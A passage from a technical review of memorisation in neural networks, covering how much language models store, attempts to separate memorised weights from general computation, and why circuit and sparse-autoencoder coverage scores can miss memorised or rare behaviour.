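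These theorems hold for idealised data. Brown and colleagues assume that the groups are independent of one another, which they call a significant simplification for language or images. A network that can work out what a nightjar is from owls and swifts has less need to store the nightjar. Dziugaite presents a theorem by Attias and colleagues that, in a class of optimisation problems with very many dimensions, every efficient learner must memorise a constant fraction of its examples on some data. But for the same class, *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025) shows how to convert any memorising learner into one that doesn't memorise and has a comparable generalisation error. So nobody has proved that a large language model must memorise, although Feldman's assumption of a long tail of rare groups is plausible for text.

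*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising has a further benefit, because a network can use rare things it has memorised to handle combinations of them that it has never seen. If so, an explanation that left out the memorised things would also fail to explain how the network handles those combinations.

### How much a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage by training small GPT-style models on random tokens, which a model can predict only by memorising. They computed how many bits they saved by using a trained model to compress its training data. As they enlarged the training set, the number of bits saved rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter. One model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000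 random sequences of 64 tokens. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

Other measurements are lower. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) puts capacity at about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts that a model has seen 1,000 times each. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeats the random-data method with its own family of very small models and gets about 0.8 bits per parameter. Capacity evidently depends on architecture and training, so any calculation based on it could be off by a factor of four or five.

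Morris and colleagues found that, with real text, memorisation per example falls once the training data exceed a model's capacity. When they removed all duplicates and used enough data, their models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones. But real training sets contain many repeats. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, ran the word-for-word completion test on 20 open models, using openings and continuations of 32 tokens each. Within each model family, the share of passages reproduced rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the model's size. OLMo 2 reproduced about 39,000 sampled passages with 1 billion parameters and about 96,000, or 2.5 times as many, with 32 billion.

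The evidence on repetition is less direct. Chen and colleagues didn't count copies of whole passages, but they found that memorised passages tend to consist of more frequent tokens, and that larger models memorise passages with less frequent ones. There were exceptions in both directions. They cite an earlier study of GPT-Neo models that did link memorisation to the number of repeats. Differences in memorisation between model families were larger still, up to a hundredfold, and Chen and colleagues attribute them largely to the training data.

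### An inventory for OLMo 3 32B

We can use these figures to estimate roughly how long a full list of memorised passages would be. OLMo 3 32B is an open model with 32 billion parameters, trained on about 6 trillion tokens. Chen and colleagues sampled 300,000 passages from each of 48 kinds of text, 14.4 million in all, and the model reproduced about 245,000 of them, or 1.7%. The rate was about 2.4% for code, 1.6% for web pages, and 0.7% for a category that includes encyclopedia articles and scientific papers.

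Six trillion tokens make about 94 billion passages of 64 tokens. At 1.7%, the model could reproduce 1.6 billion of them. The sample weighted every kind of text equally, unlike the real training data, but the rates for the three categories imply a range of only 0.7 to 2.3 billion. Some of these passages are easy to guess, though Cooper and colleagues' results suggest that most are not. Many others must be copies of one another, and a software licence that appears 10,000 times needs only one entry.

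As a check, the model can store about 115 billion bits at 3.6 bits per parameter. Suppose general patterns alone gave a loss of 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, per token. Storing a 32-token continuation would then take about 92 bits, so the model would have room for at most 1.25 billion different continuations, or about 280 million at the lower figure of 0.8 bits per parameter. Predictable passages take less room, but the general patterns need room too. A full inventory would therefore probably have hundreds of millions of entries. It would still miss text that the model has stored but doesn't reproduce word for word, as with most of *The Da Vinci Code* in Llama 3.1 70B.

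One person reading an entry a minute would need about 950 years to read 500 million entries. Because OLMo's training data are public, a computer could compile the list by prompting the model with every passage. But the list would not show which weights store each entry, or which entries help the model with new text. Finding out whether passages from the rarest groups help would require new text on the scale of the original 6 trillion tokens.

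## Can the memorised part of a network be separated from the rest?

Anyone who wants to leave memorised examples out of an explanation, or describe them only as a class, must be able to tell which parts of the network store them. This is easy in some small artificial networks. In language models, researchers can suppress most word-for-word recitation, but so far this has also damaged other abilities.

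### Toy networks

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to compress lists of 10,000 numbers into two numbers and reconstruct the lists from those. About ten numbers in each list were above zero, at random positions. Each position counts as a feature, and because the network has two hidden numbers, it represents each feature as a direction in a plane.

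With a small training set, the directions of the features looked randomly scattered, but Henighan and colleagues found that the training examples landed at evenly spaced points around a circle in the plane, each in its own direction. With a large training set, five features formed a pentagon and the other 9,995 were largely not represented. At sizes in between, neither pattern fitted, and more data sometimes increased the test loss.

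So memorisation can look disordered from one point of view and be very orderly from another. However, the researchers chose this task to make the effect as clean as possible, using examples that rarely share a feature, whereas real photographs and sentences share many.

Even here, memorised examples affected how the network represented general features. In an extension published with the paper, Adam Jermyn repeated one example five times in a training set of 30,000. The network represented that example with its own direction and dropped one of the five general features to make room. When more than five examples were repeated, it dropped all five features.

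Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, looked for memorised examples in a slightly more realistic network, which classified handwritten digits using 512 hidden units. If $h_i$ is the network's internal activity on image $i$, Olah's score for that image is

$$D_i^* = \max_v \frac{(v\cdot h_i)^2}{\sum_j (v\cdot h_j)^2}$$

The score is 1 if some direction $v$ responds to that image and to no other, and much lower if the image shares all its directions with many others. A few images scored almost 100 times higher than typical ones, and they tended to be strange-looking digits. Olah calls this evidence far from conclusive. An odd image might produce odd activity even in a network that had memorised nothing. Marius Hobbhahn, who replicated the result, also warns that the score can look meaningful before the calculation has converged.

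### Modular addition

The cleanest separation is in a network that learned addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 = 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the rest. It learned to do the other sums only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

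The finished network adds by rotation. It turns each number into angles at five frequencies $w_k$, combines the angles with trigonometric identities, and computes $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ for every candidate answer $c$. The cosine is largest when $c$ is correct, and summing over the five frequencies widens the gap between the correct answer and the others.

There is no reason to expect a memorised table of sums to favour those five frequencies, so Nanda and colleagues could measure the general algorithm and memorisation separately. They first kept only those frequencies in the outputs, which gave the loss of the general algorithm on its own. They then removed only those frequencies and measured the loss on the training sums, which showed how much the network still relied on memorisation.

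For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised the training sums. Between 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually came to rely on the algorithm to do those sums, while its test loss hardly changed. The test loss then dropped suddenly as weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, removed what remained of the memorised table. Deleting everything outside the key frequencies from the finished network lowered the loss by 70%.

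Barez and colleagues describe grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one. Weight decay favours the general circuit because it can produce the same outputs with smaller weights. This account correctly predicted that a network that has learned to generalise can go back to memorising if training continues on too few examples.

The middle of training is more relevant to explanation than the end, because the memorised table then affected the network's answers to sums it had never seen. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the table at that stage as noise that badly hampered the general algorithm. Someone who described the algorithm perfectly but left out the table would have expected the network to do better on new sums than it did.

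Nanda and colleagues could separate the memorised part only because they had already worked out the general algorithm. They identified the five frequencies in the finished network, and what the network had memorised was whatever remained after subtracting the algorithm. Nobody has a comparable description of the general computation in a large language model, so the memorised part cannot be isolated this way.

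### Five channels per memorised image

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, looked for the memorised part of image classifiers. They gave wrong labels to 10% of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and then trained a network on the set.

No single layer held the wrong labels. Maini and colleagues reset one layer at a time to its random starting values and retrained it using only correctly labelled images. For most layers, the network went back to giving the mislabelled images their wrong labels, so the other layers evidently already held enough information to produce them.

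Individual channels (detectors that the network applies across the whole image) were more revealing. For each of 2,000 images, the researchers switched off channels one at a time, choosing those that mattered most to that image and least to others, until the prediction changed. This took an average of 5.1 channels for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones.

A small disturbance to the five channels changes the network's answer, but the memorised label may not be stored there. The network has far too few channels for each of 5,000 mislabelled images to have its own five, so the same channels must also serve other images. A memorised label may also be easier to dislodge simply because so much of what the network has learned favours the correct one.

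The paper's best-known result, a fall in accuracy on the mislabelled images, comes from a different experiment. Maini and colleagues trained a new network in which some channels were always on and others came on only for particular training images. This gave each image a few channels in which the network could store whatever was peculiar to that image. After training, they switched off all the image-specific channels. Accuracy on the mislabelled images, measured against their wrong labels, fell from 99.3% to 3.1%, while accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%.

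It is possible to build a network from which memorised examples can be removed almost cleanly, but it doesn't follow that the same is true of a network trained in the ordinary way. Even in the purpose-built network, removing them lowered accuracy on the correctly labelled training images from 99.9% to 90.8%. Most of the images it then got wrong were ambiguous, mislabelled in the original dataset, or unusual. According to Feldman's theory, unusual images like these are worth memorising.

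### Splitting weights by curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to separate memorisation from the rest of ordinary language models without first working out the general algorithm. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move slightly in a given direction. For a single memorised passage, some directions are very steep, because a small change ruins the recitation. In the average over many passages, these become the flat directions that Goodfire described.

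Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1,000 for one passage in 10,000 and zero for all others. Its average curvature is 0.1. A direction used for every passage, with a curvature of 5 for each, has an average of 5, which is 50 times as high. Ranking directions by average curvature should therefore put shared computation at the top and individual memories at the bottom.

Computing the curvature of every direction exactly is impossible for a large model, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each weight matrix $W$, they recorded the inputs to the matrix and the gradients at its output, which measure how much the loss would change if the output changed. They then rewrote the matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

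$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad \text{curvature of piece } (i,j) \approx \lambda_i \mu_j$$

Here $v_j$ is a recurring pattern in the inputs, and $\mu_j$ is its average strength. $u_i$ is a pattern in the gradients, and $\lambda_i$ is how much the loss depends on it. The coefficient $C_{ij}$ measures how strongly the matrix connects the two patterns. A piece has high curvature if its input pattern is common and the loss depends heavily on its output.

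They kept the highest-curvature pieces that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. In OLMo 2 7B, which has 32 layers, they did this to two matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. They didn't need a list of memorised passages to make the split, but they used one to choose the layers and the 60% threshold.

In layer 22, the flattest half of the pieces responded 23% more strongly to memorised passages than to ordinary text, while the steepest tenth responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text. Both groups responded to both kinds of text, so they differed only in degree.

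The edit still removed most recitation. The test passages were ones the model could continue word for word for 48 tokens when given the first 64. It reproduced 99.9% of them before the edit and 3.4% afterwards. On a separate set of historical quotations, the rate fell to 16.1%. A rival method, which uses a list of memorised passages to learn which parameters to delete, did about as well on passages like those on its list, but the model still recited 60% of the quotations. Memorised texts therefore seem to share some property that the curvature method can detect without being given examples of them.

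On ordinary text, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) rose from 19.04 to 22.84, an increase in average loss of 0.18 nats per token. The table gives the model's accuracy on some of the tasks that Merullo and colleagues tested.

| Task | Before (%) | After (%) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised passages | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3% |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 16% |
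| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 40% |
| School maths word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66% |
| Factual questions (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74% |
| Trivia questions, no source supplied | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83% |
| Trivia questions, source supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95% |
| Evaluating true/false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106% |

Curvature may not be essential. Merullo and colleagues also tried removing the pieces that contribute least to the size of each matrix, which requires no data. In the same model this cut recitation to 3.0% for the passages and 17.5% for the quotations, with slightly lower perplexity. Curvature did have an advantage in a smaller model, which still recited 28% of the quotations after the curvature edit and 40% after the simpler one.

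The edit does not necessarily erase any memorised text. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed the memories completely, and they expect some to resurface after further training. When they varied the position of the prompts, the average length of text that the edited model reproduced rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

The same edit worked better on an image classifier trained with 10% wrong labels. After the edit, the network gave 3.5% of the mislabelled images their wrong training label, down from 81.6%, and gave 66.5% their true label, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new images also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network must already have been able to classify most of the mislabelled images correctly, but the memorised labels had been overriding this ability.

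### Why facts and arithmetic blur the boundary

Removing the flat pieces made OLMo worse at arithmetic, so they held more than memorised passages. In one word problem, about the number of sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote out the same working as the original model and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the answer as 220 instead of 260.

OLMo may have memorised many small sums. Or it may have a general method for adding, but use it so rarely that it looks flat in an average over ordinary text. Merullo and colleagues say they can't tell from their results which is true, and that flat directions could hold "precise and sophisticated structure". The network that learned modular addition shows that a transformer can have a fully general method for arithmetic. If a language model trained mostly on prose had such a method, a ranking by average curvature might well class it as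 memorisation.

The damage to facts fits the same pattern. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, barely changed, but accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% relative to the original. The model has to store both kinds of fact individually, but the edit mostly preserved those that come up often.

Curvature therefore measures how general a piece is by how often the network uses it, not by how varied the inputs are. An explanation that kept only the steep pieces would omit most memorised passages, but it would also omit rare facts and perhaps a general method for addition.

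The result also depends on which data are used to average the curvature. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, repeated the experiment on a small image classifier in which they could calculate each layer's curvature exactly. They again gave 10% of the training images wrong labels. When they measured curvature across the whole network using only correctly labelled images, the steep directions captured the real task and largely ignored the wrong labels. When they included the mislabelled images, this separation broke down, although some of it remained in individual layers.

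So the method worked best when the researchers already knew which examples to exclude. Its success also depended on the layer. In another version, the researchers added 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels. Keeping only the 45 steepest directions in the first layer preserved nearly all the accuracy on real photographs but reduced accuracy on the noise images to below 30%. In the last layer, no number of directions separated the photographs from the noise images.

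### Memorised answers that reuse general computation

A memorised answer may be hard to isolate because the network computes it partly with mechanisms it also uses for other inputs. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (*Reason to Rote*, 2025) trained a small transformer on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong answers. For example, the answer to 3012 + 2473 might be given as 7143 instead of 5485.

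The network first learned to add. By step 4,000 it gave the correct answer to almost all of the corrupted problems, although it had been trained only on wrong answers to them. About 1,000 steps later it began to memorise the wrong answers, but it still calculated the correct ones. Du and colleagues read off the network's provisional answer one layer before the end and found the correct first digit about half the time and the memorised one about a tenth of the time. The final layer then replaced the correct digit with the memorised one.

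A second task used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", again with some wrong answers in the training data. When Du and colleagues removed the mentor's identity from the network's internal activity, the network became substantially worse at recalling memorised answers, even though it does not need to work out who Adam's mentor is to recite a memorised wrong answer. The circuits for general reasoning appeared to be subsets of the circuits for memorised answers.

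If that holds more widely, the separation works in only one direction. A researcher could describe how the network adds without mentioning the corrupted sums, but explaining how it produces a corrupted sum would require explaining how it adds. This would somewhat support Vaintrob's position, since Vaintrob wants to describe the general part. But these were small networks with one task and few wrong answers, and a language model has many general circuits that could be entangled with its memories.

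### Memorisation over the course of training

If memorisation and generalisation happened at different stages of training, timing might offer another way to separate them. The network trained on modular addition memorised before it generalised, but Du and colleagues' experiments showed the opposite order. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, found that the two happen together in the Pythia family of language models. By step 10,000, early in training, the one-billion-parameter model could predict more than 80% of the tokens in passages it would eventually memorise, nearly twice the share for other passages. Its score on a basic grammar test first levelled off at about the same time.

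Eichin and colleagues traced how each part of a training update changed the loss on a given passage $x$. The contribution of a training example $z$ is

$$I^z(x) = -\,\|\Phi(x)\|\;\|u^z\|\;\cos(\Phi(x), u^z)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on $x$, averaged over the update, and $u^z$ is the part of the update due to $z$. The loss on $x$ falls if the two point in similar directions. The contribution is larger if the loss on $x$ is sensitive to the weights or if $z$ moves them a long way. (They simulated these updates at saved checkpoints and left out one part of the optimiser, so the figures are approximate.)

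Researchers compared memorised passages that appear more than five times in the training data with rarer ones. Updates from other training data tended to undo the model's memory of the frequently repeated passages, especially in the lowest layers, so the model needed repeated exposure to keep it. On average, those updates had almost no effect on memory of the rarer passages. This suggests that the rarer memories are easier to treat as a separate part of the model than the frequently repeated ones, which constantly conflict with the rest of what the model learns.

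Eichin and colleagues then zeroed the parameters that had contributed most to memorising their 64 sample passages. Zeroing about two in every 100,000 parameters was enough to stop the billion-parameter model from reproducing any of the passages, and the loss on other passages rose by less than 0.1 nats. In models up to that size, they got a similar result by disabling a single attention head.

The model probably uses this one head to retrieve all the passages, since a single head is unlikely to contain the text of every one. If so, memorisation would be easier to explain than Vaintrob supposes, although the contents would still differ from passage to passage. The evidence is limited to 64 passages, and Eichin and colleagues say the effects on the model's other predictions remain unclear.

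The list of memorised passages was slightly unstable. When Eichin and colleagues repeated an earlier study's word-for-word test, between 10% and 20% of the passages that study had recorded as memorised failed, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers.

### Damage from repeated data

Memorising can also change which general circuits a network develops. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained language models on mostly unique text, with a small portion repeated many times. When they repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, so that it made up 10% of the training tokens, a model with 800 million parameters did only about as well on new text as a model half its size.

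They explain this with rough arithmetic. A model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, and one with 400 million has a loss of about 2.2. If the larger model memorises the repeated tenth of its training data perfectly and becomes as bad as the smaller one on everything else, its average training loss is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98. This is slightly below 2.0, so training favours memorising the repeated data even though the model gets worse on the rest. The harm is greatest at intermediate amounts of repetition, because the model can't memorise data that is repeated too few times, and a very small repeated set takes little capacity to memorise.

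Repeated training data harmed copying most. When repeated data made up 3% of the training data, at the most harmful number of repeats, models predicted new text as if they were at most 1.15 times smaller, but when tested on copying a paragraph they had just read, they performed as if they were up to three times smaller. Induction heads, the attention heads that continue earlier patterns, also got worse at finding those patterns. In one two-layer model, the probability of completing "Dursley" correctly on its second appearance fell from 92% to 10%.

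Hernandez and colleagues checked whether the induction heads had become weaker or whether other heads were interfering with them, and found no clear evidence of either. Jermyn's toy network, which dropped a general feature to make room for a repeated example, shows how such damage could happen, but nobody has shown that this happened in Hernandez's networks.

An account of these models could describe the damaged induction heads accurately without listing any of the repeated passages, but it couldn't explain why the heads copy so badly. A researcher who assumed that they worked like the induction heads in other models would expect much better copying.

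Anyone who leaves memorisation out of an explanation should check that the general part of the network, run by itself on new inputs, behaves like the whole network. In modular addition, it does at the end of training but not in the middle. The edited version of OLMo fails this check because it is worse than the original at predicting new text and much worse at arithmetic.

### What one memorisation circuit would take to describe

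A full description of how the network recalls the corrupted sum 3012 + 2473 = 7143 would start with which parts of the input identify this problem, and how much they could change before the network reverted to ordinary addition. Du and colleagues found that the network combined evidence from several input digits and intermediate results. They found no simple look-up table with the problem as its key.

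Du and colleagues found that neurons in the higher layers fit the wrong answers by slightly shifting activity patterns that they already use for ordinary sums. The description would then have to explain how the network calculates the correct first digit, 5, how the final layer turns it into a 7, and why the same shift doesn't change the answer to 3012 + 2474. It should also predict the effect of removing the shift, which is presumably that the network answers 5485.

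A memorised paragraph would need a fuller description. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) summarises evidence that a model recalls a passage from many triggers in the opening text. These triggers encode some influential tokens of the continuation, and the model fills in the rest using its general knowledge of language. The description would have to list the triggers, identify which tokens the model stores and which it could have predicted, and trace how both reach the output.

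No one has yet given all of this for a memorised paragraph. Du and colleagues come closest, but for a corrupted sum, and much of their description explains how the network adds. A description of another corrupted sum could reuse that part and add only the new details.

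## What do scores of explanatory coverage miss?

Researchers seldom describe a network in anything close to the detail needed to explain one corrupted sum. They usually publish a partial explanation with a score for how much of the network it accounts for. Most of these scores are averages, which can be nearly perfect even when the explanation omits everything the network has memorised.

### What the scores average over

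Loss recovered compares three losses on the same text:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{explanation}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

$L_{\text{explanation}}$ is the loss when the explanation replaces the model, or the part of the model that it explains. The baseline may be an untrained network, or the trained one with that part's output set to zero. Each loss is an average over all tokens in the test text, so the last word of a rare quotation has the same weight as any occurrence of "the".

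Researchers who study circuits usually work with the prompts of a single task and measure normalised faithfulness. For each prompt, they take the margin $m$, which is the network's score for the correct answer minus its highest score for a wrong one. (These scores are logits, the raw numbers that a network converts into probabilities.) Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, write it as

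$$F = \frac{\bar m_C - \bar m_\emptyset}{\bar m_M - \bar m_\emptyset}$$

where $\bar m$ is the average margin over the task's prompts, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit and $\emptyset$ is an empty circuit. An $F$ of 1 means that the circuit favours correct answers as strongly as the model does on average. The two may still disagree on many prompts, because a circuit that is too confident on some can make up for being wrong on others.

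Completeness is about whether the circuit contains every part that contributes to the task. One test deletes the same set of parts $K$ from the circuit and from the whole model, and looks for the largest difference between them:

$$\text{incompleteness} = \max_{K \subseteq C}\; \left|\,\bar m_{C \setminus K} - \bar m_{M \setminus K}\,\right|$$

Completeness detects backup components that faithfulness misses. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, has backup attention heads that copy a name when the heads that normally copy it are switched off. A circuit without the backups could have an $F$ close to 1, but deleting the main heads from both the circuit and the model would break only the circuit. (A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so in practice researchers can test only some of them.) But completeness also averages over the task's prompts, so a component that matters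 for one prompt in a thousand hardly affects the score.

### One token in a thousand

Suppose a language model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token and the baseline has a loss of 10.8, a gap of 8.8. Suppose also that memorisation lowers the model's loss by 5 nats on one token in every thousand. That averages 0.005 nats per token, or about 0.06% of the gap. An explanation that covered everything except the memorised tokens would have a loss of 2.005 and would recover 99.94% of the loss.

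That explanation would be badly wrong on the memorised tokens, giving the correct token a probability of 0.6% where the model gave it 90%. Even if we scored it only on those tokens, it would recover 53% of the loss, because the baseline does so much worse.

A poor baseline also lets an n-gram model score 77%, so a stricter baseline seems the obvious remedy. The table shows how two explanations would score against three baselines, using made-up but plausible losses.

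| Explanation | Loss (nats) | Against an untrained network (10.8) | Against token frequencies alone (7.0) | Against an n-gram model (4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram model | 4.0 | 77% | 60% | 0% |
| Everything except memorised tokens | 2.005 | 99.94% | 99.90% | 99.75% |

The stricter baselines reveal the n-gram model's weakness but barely change the second explanation's score, because memorised tokens are too rare to affect an average much under any baseline.

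(N-gram models are still useful if nobody mistakes them for a full explanation. Nguyen, in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, approximates a transformer's predictions with simple rules based on n-gram counts, and obtains from this a way to detect overfitting during training without any held-out data.)

Removing the flat pieces of OLMo 2 7B's weights gives a real example of the same problem. The edited model's loss is only 0.18 nats higher than the original's, so as an explanation of the original it would recover about 98% of the loss against a baseline of 10.8 nats. Yet it can no longer recite most memorised passages and is much worse at arithmetic.

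### Circuits that lose the model's mistakes

Zhang, Geng and colleagues looked for a similar gap in circuits by splitting prompts into those a model gets right and those it gets wrong. Their main task was indirect object identification. Given "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model should continue with "Sara". GPT-2 small preferred the correct name on about 99.1% of 100,000 test prompts and got 884 wrong.

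The researchers tested circuits from three automated methods and one that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. In the main test, they replaced the output of everything outside the circuit with its average over similar prompts, then checked how often the circuit chose the same name as the full model.

| Circuit | Faithfulness $F$ | Agreement where the model is right (%) | Agreement where the model is wrong (%) |
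|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5 | 15.2 |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3 | 11.8 |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1 | 41.7 |
| Edge Pruning, about 264 connections | 1.486 | 98.3 | 11.4 |

A rule that always gave the correct name would agree with GPT-2 small on 99.1% of all prompts. Each of the four circuits agrees with the model less often than this rule would, although the manual circuit has an $F$ of 0.956. The Edge Pruning circuit has the highest $F$ because it favours the correct name more strongly than the model does, which makes it poorly suited to reproducing the model's mistakes. All three automated methods searched for circuits that matched the model's full output probabilities, whether or not the model's answer was correct.

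Most of the gap in agreement between correct answers and errors remains after accounting for close calls, where any small disturbance changes the answer. Zhang, Geng and colleagues paired 805 of the model's 884 errors each with a prompt it answered correctly but on which it had been about equally undecided (within 0.1 logits). On these pairs, the manual circuit agreed with the model on 94.9% of the correct answers and 14.8% of the errors. The gap for EAP-IG shrank from 57 points to 40, so close calls explain part of it, but the gaps for the other three stayed near 80.

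Results on other tasks were less clear. On multiple-choice science questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections in Llama 3.1 8B preserved 80.0% of the model's correct answers and 54.9% of its errors. It preserved only 46.7% of the correct answers that were close calls, so close calls could account for the gap. On a task about completing the documentation of Python functions, one circuit reproduced more of the model's errors (69.4%) than of its correct answers (65.6%). The manual circuit for the same task had a gap of 41 points in favour of correct answers. This gap fell to 8 points when the researchers replaced the parts missing from the circuit with activity from altered prompts instead of averages, mostly because the circuit then preserved only 47.2% of the correct answers, down from 77.1%.

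Rarity only partly explains why circuits miss a model's errors. Gemma 2 2B wrongly answered 38% of the science questions used to find its circuit, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of the correct answers and 54.4% of the errors. On the name task, giving errors half the weight in the ACDC search raised the circuit's agreement with the model on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered it on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

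### Repairing the circuit

Putting back some of the omitted attention heads worked much better. Zhang, Geng and colleagues started from the manual circuit, searched 3,574 possible additions, each a single head at one position in the sentence, and chose 63. On 26,000 new prompts, the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. The circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors and 106 fewer of its correct answers. On another 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the 0.5 the researchers had allowed.

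Making the circuit bigger or shifting it towards the wrong name accounts for only part of the gain. Random additions of the same kind reproduced 17% to 41% of the errors. A constant bias towards the repeated name, with the same loss of correct answers, reproduced 20%.

The repair also shows what the original circuit had missed. In GPT-2 small, some heads normally stop the model from copying the repeated name, in this case "Courtney". The added heads pass those heads information about other words in the sentence, such as the object that changes hands. Replacing the information about the object with information about a snack switched the circuit to the correct name on 107 of the 137 recovered errors. So the choice of name sometimes depends on whether Courtney gives away a bone or a snack, which the original circuit does not show. But the repaired explanation is much larger, with 89 head positions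 instead of 26.

None of this shows that the errors are memorised. The prompts are artificial sentences, and nobody has checked whether GPT-2 small would still make these mistakes if it were trained without particular examples. The influence of "bone" could just as well come from a general association that thousands of sentences support. The experiment is relevant because it shows that a circuit can pass the usual test while omitting parts of the network that determine particular answers. A circuit would omit memorised examples in the same way.

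The details of the test can raise the score too. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of running a circuit on a task that involved copying a sequence of tokens. The usual way keeps every outgoing connection from each component in the circuit, including many that the search for the circuit never selected. Keeping only the selected connections lowered accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

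They also found that circuits for copying rare tokens had different connections from circuits for copying common ones but did the same job. A researcher who looked only at the connections might wrongly conclude that the model had a special mechanism for rare tokens. The search did find circuits that worked differently in a control experiment, where the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. Each circuit worked poorly on the other's task. Circuit methods can therefore find memorisation if the test prompts require it.

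### What sparse autoencoders leave out

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. To score it, they replace that activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how much the model's loss rises.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced GPT-4's activity with a reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million features. The autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss, measured against setting the activity to zero. But with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. Gao and colleagues prefer the second figure because setting the activity to zero is another very poor baseline.

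Both figures can be right because large increases in compute produce small reductions in loss. Suppose that ten times as much compute lowers the loss by a tenth. If the full model has a loss of 2.0 nats, a model with a tenth of the compute has a loss of about 2.2, and so recovers 97.5% of the loss against a baseline of 10.8. An n-gram model with a loss of 4.0 matches a model trained with about one four-millionth of the full model's compute. The explanation that omits only memorised tokens matches one trained with about 95% of it. Restating loss as compute therefore makes that omission look like 5% rather than 0.06%, although 95% would still sound like an excellent score.

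The conversion requires a reliable curve of loss against compute for similar models, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial model. It also doesn't show what the explanation leaves out. Finding that out requires looking for particular things the model has learned.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether the features they found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet covered specific concepts. They gave the model a prompt that named a concept, took the five most active features and had the model describe what each responds to. A person then judged whether any description specifically matched the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary, with 34 million features, had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

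How often a concept appeared in the training text largely determined whether it had a feature. Only about 12 million of the 34 million features were live, meaning that they became active at least once on a large sample of text. A dictionary had a 50% chance of including a concept when the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. Templeton and colleagues therefore estimate that finding a feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live features.

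The fan quotation would be far harder to find. If it appears 30 times in 6 trillion tokens, or once every 200 billion, then by the same rule it would need a dictionary of about 200 billion live features, six times the number of parameters in OLMo 3 32B. The quotation might also be missing from the autoencoder's training data. Gao and colleagues trained theirs on 40 billion tokens, which would most likely not include such a quotation.

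A dictionary may represent information that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that a dictionary with features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" can represent New York City without a feature for the city itself. The 60% is the share of boroughs with their own features, and the dictionary may represent some of the others through combinations. This is less likely to work for a memorised quotation, because there may be no combination of general features that specifies its exact words.

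*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* distinguishes the probability that a feature is relevant when it is active from the probability that the autoencoder finds a feature if it is important. Templeton and colleagues tested the first, which they called specificity, but only the second measures coverage.

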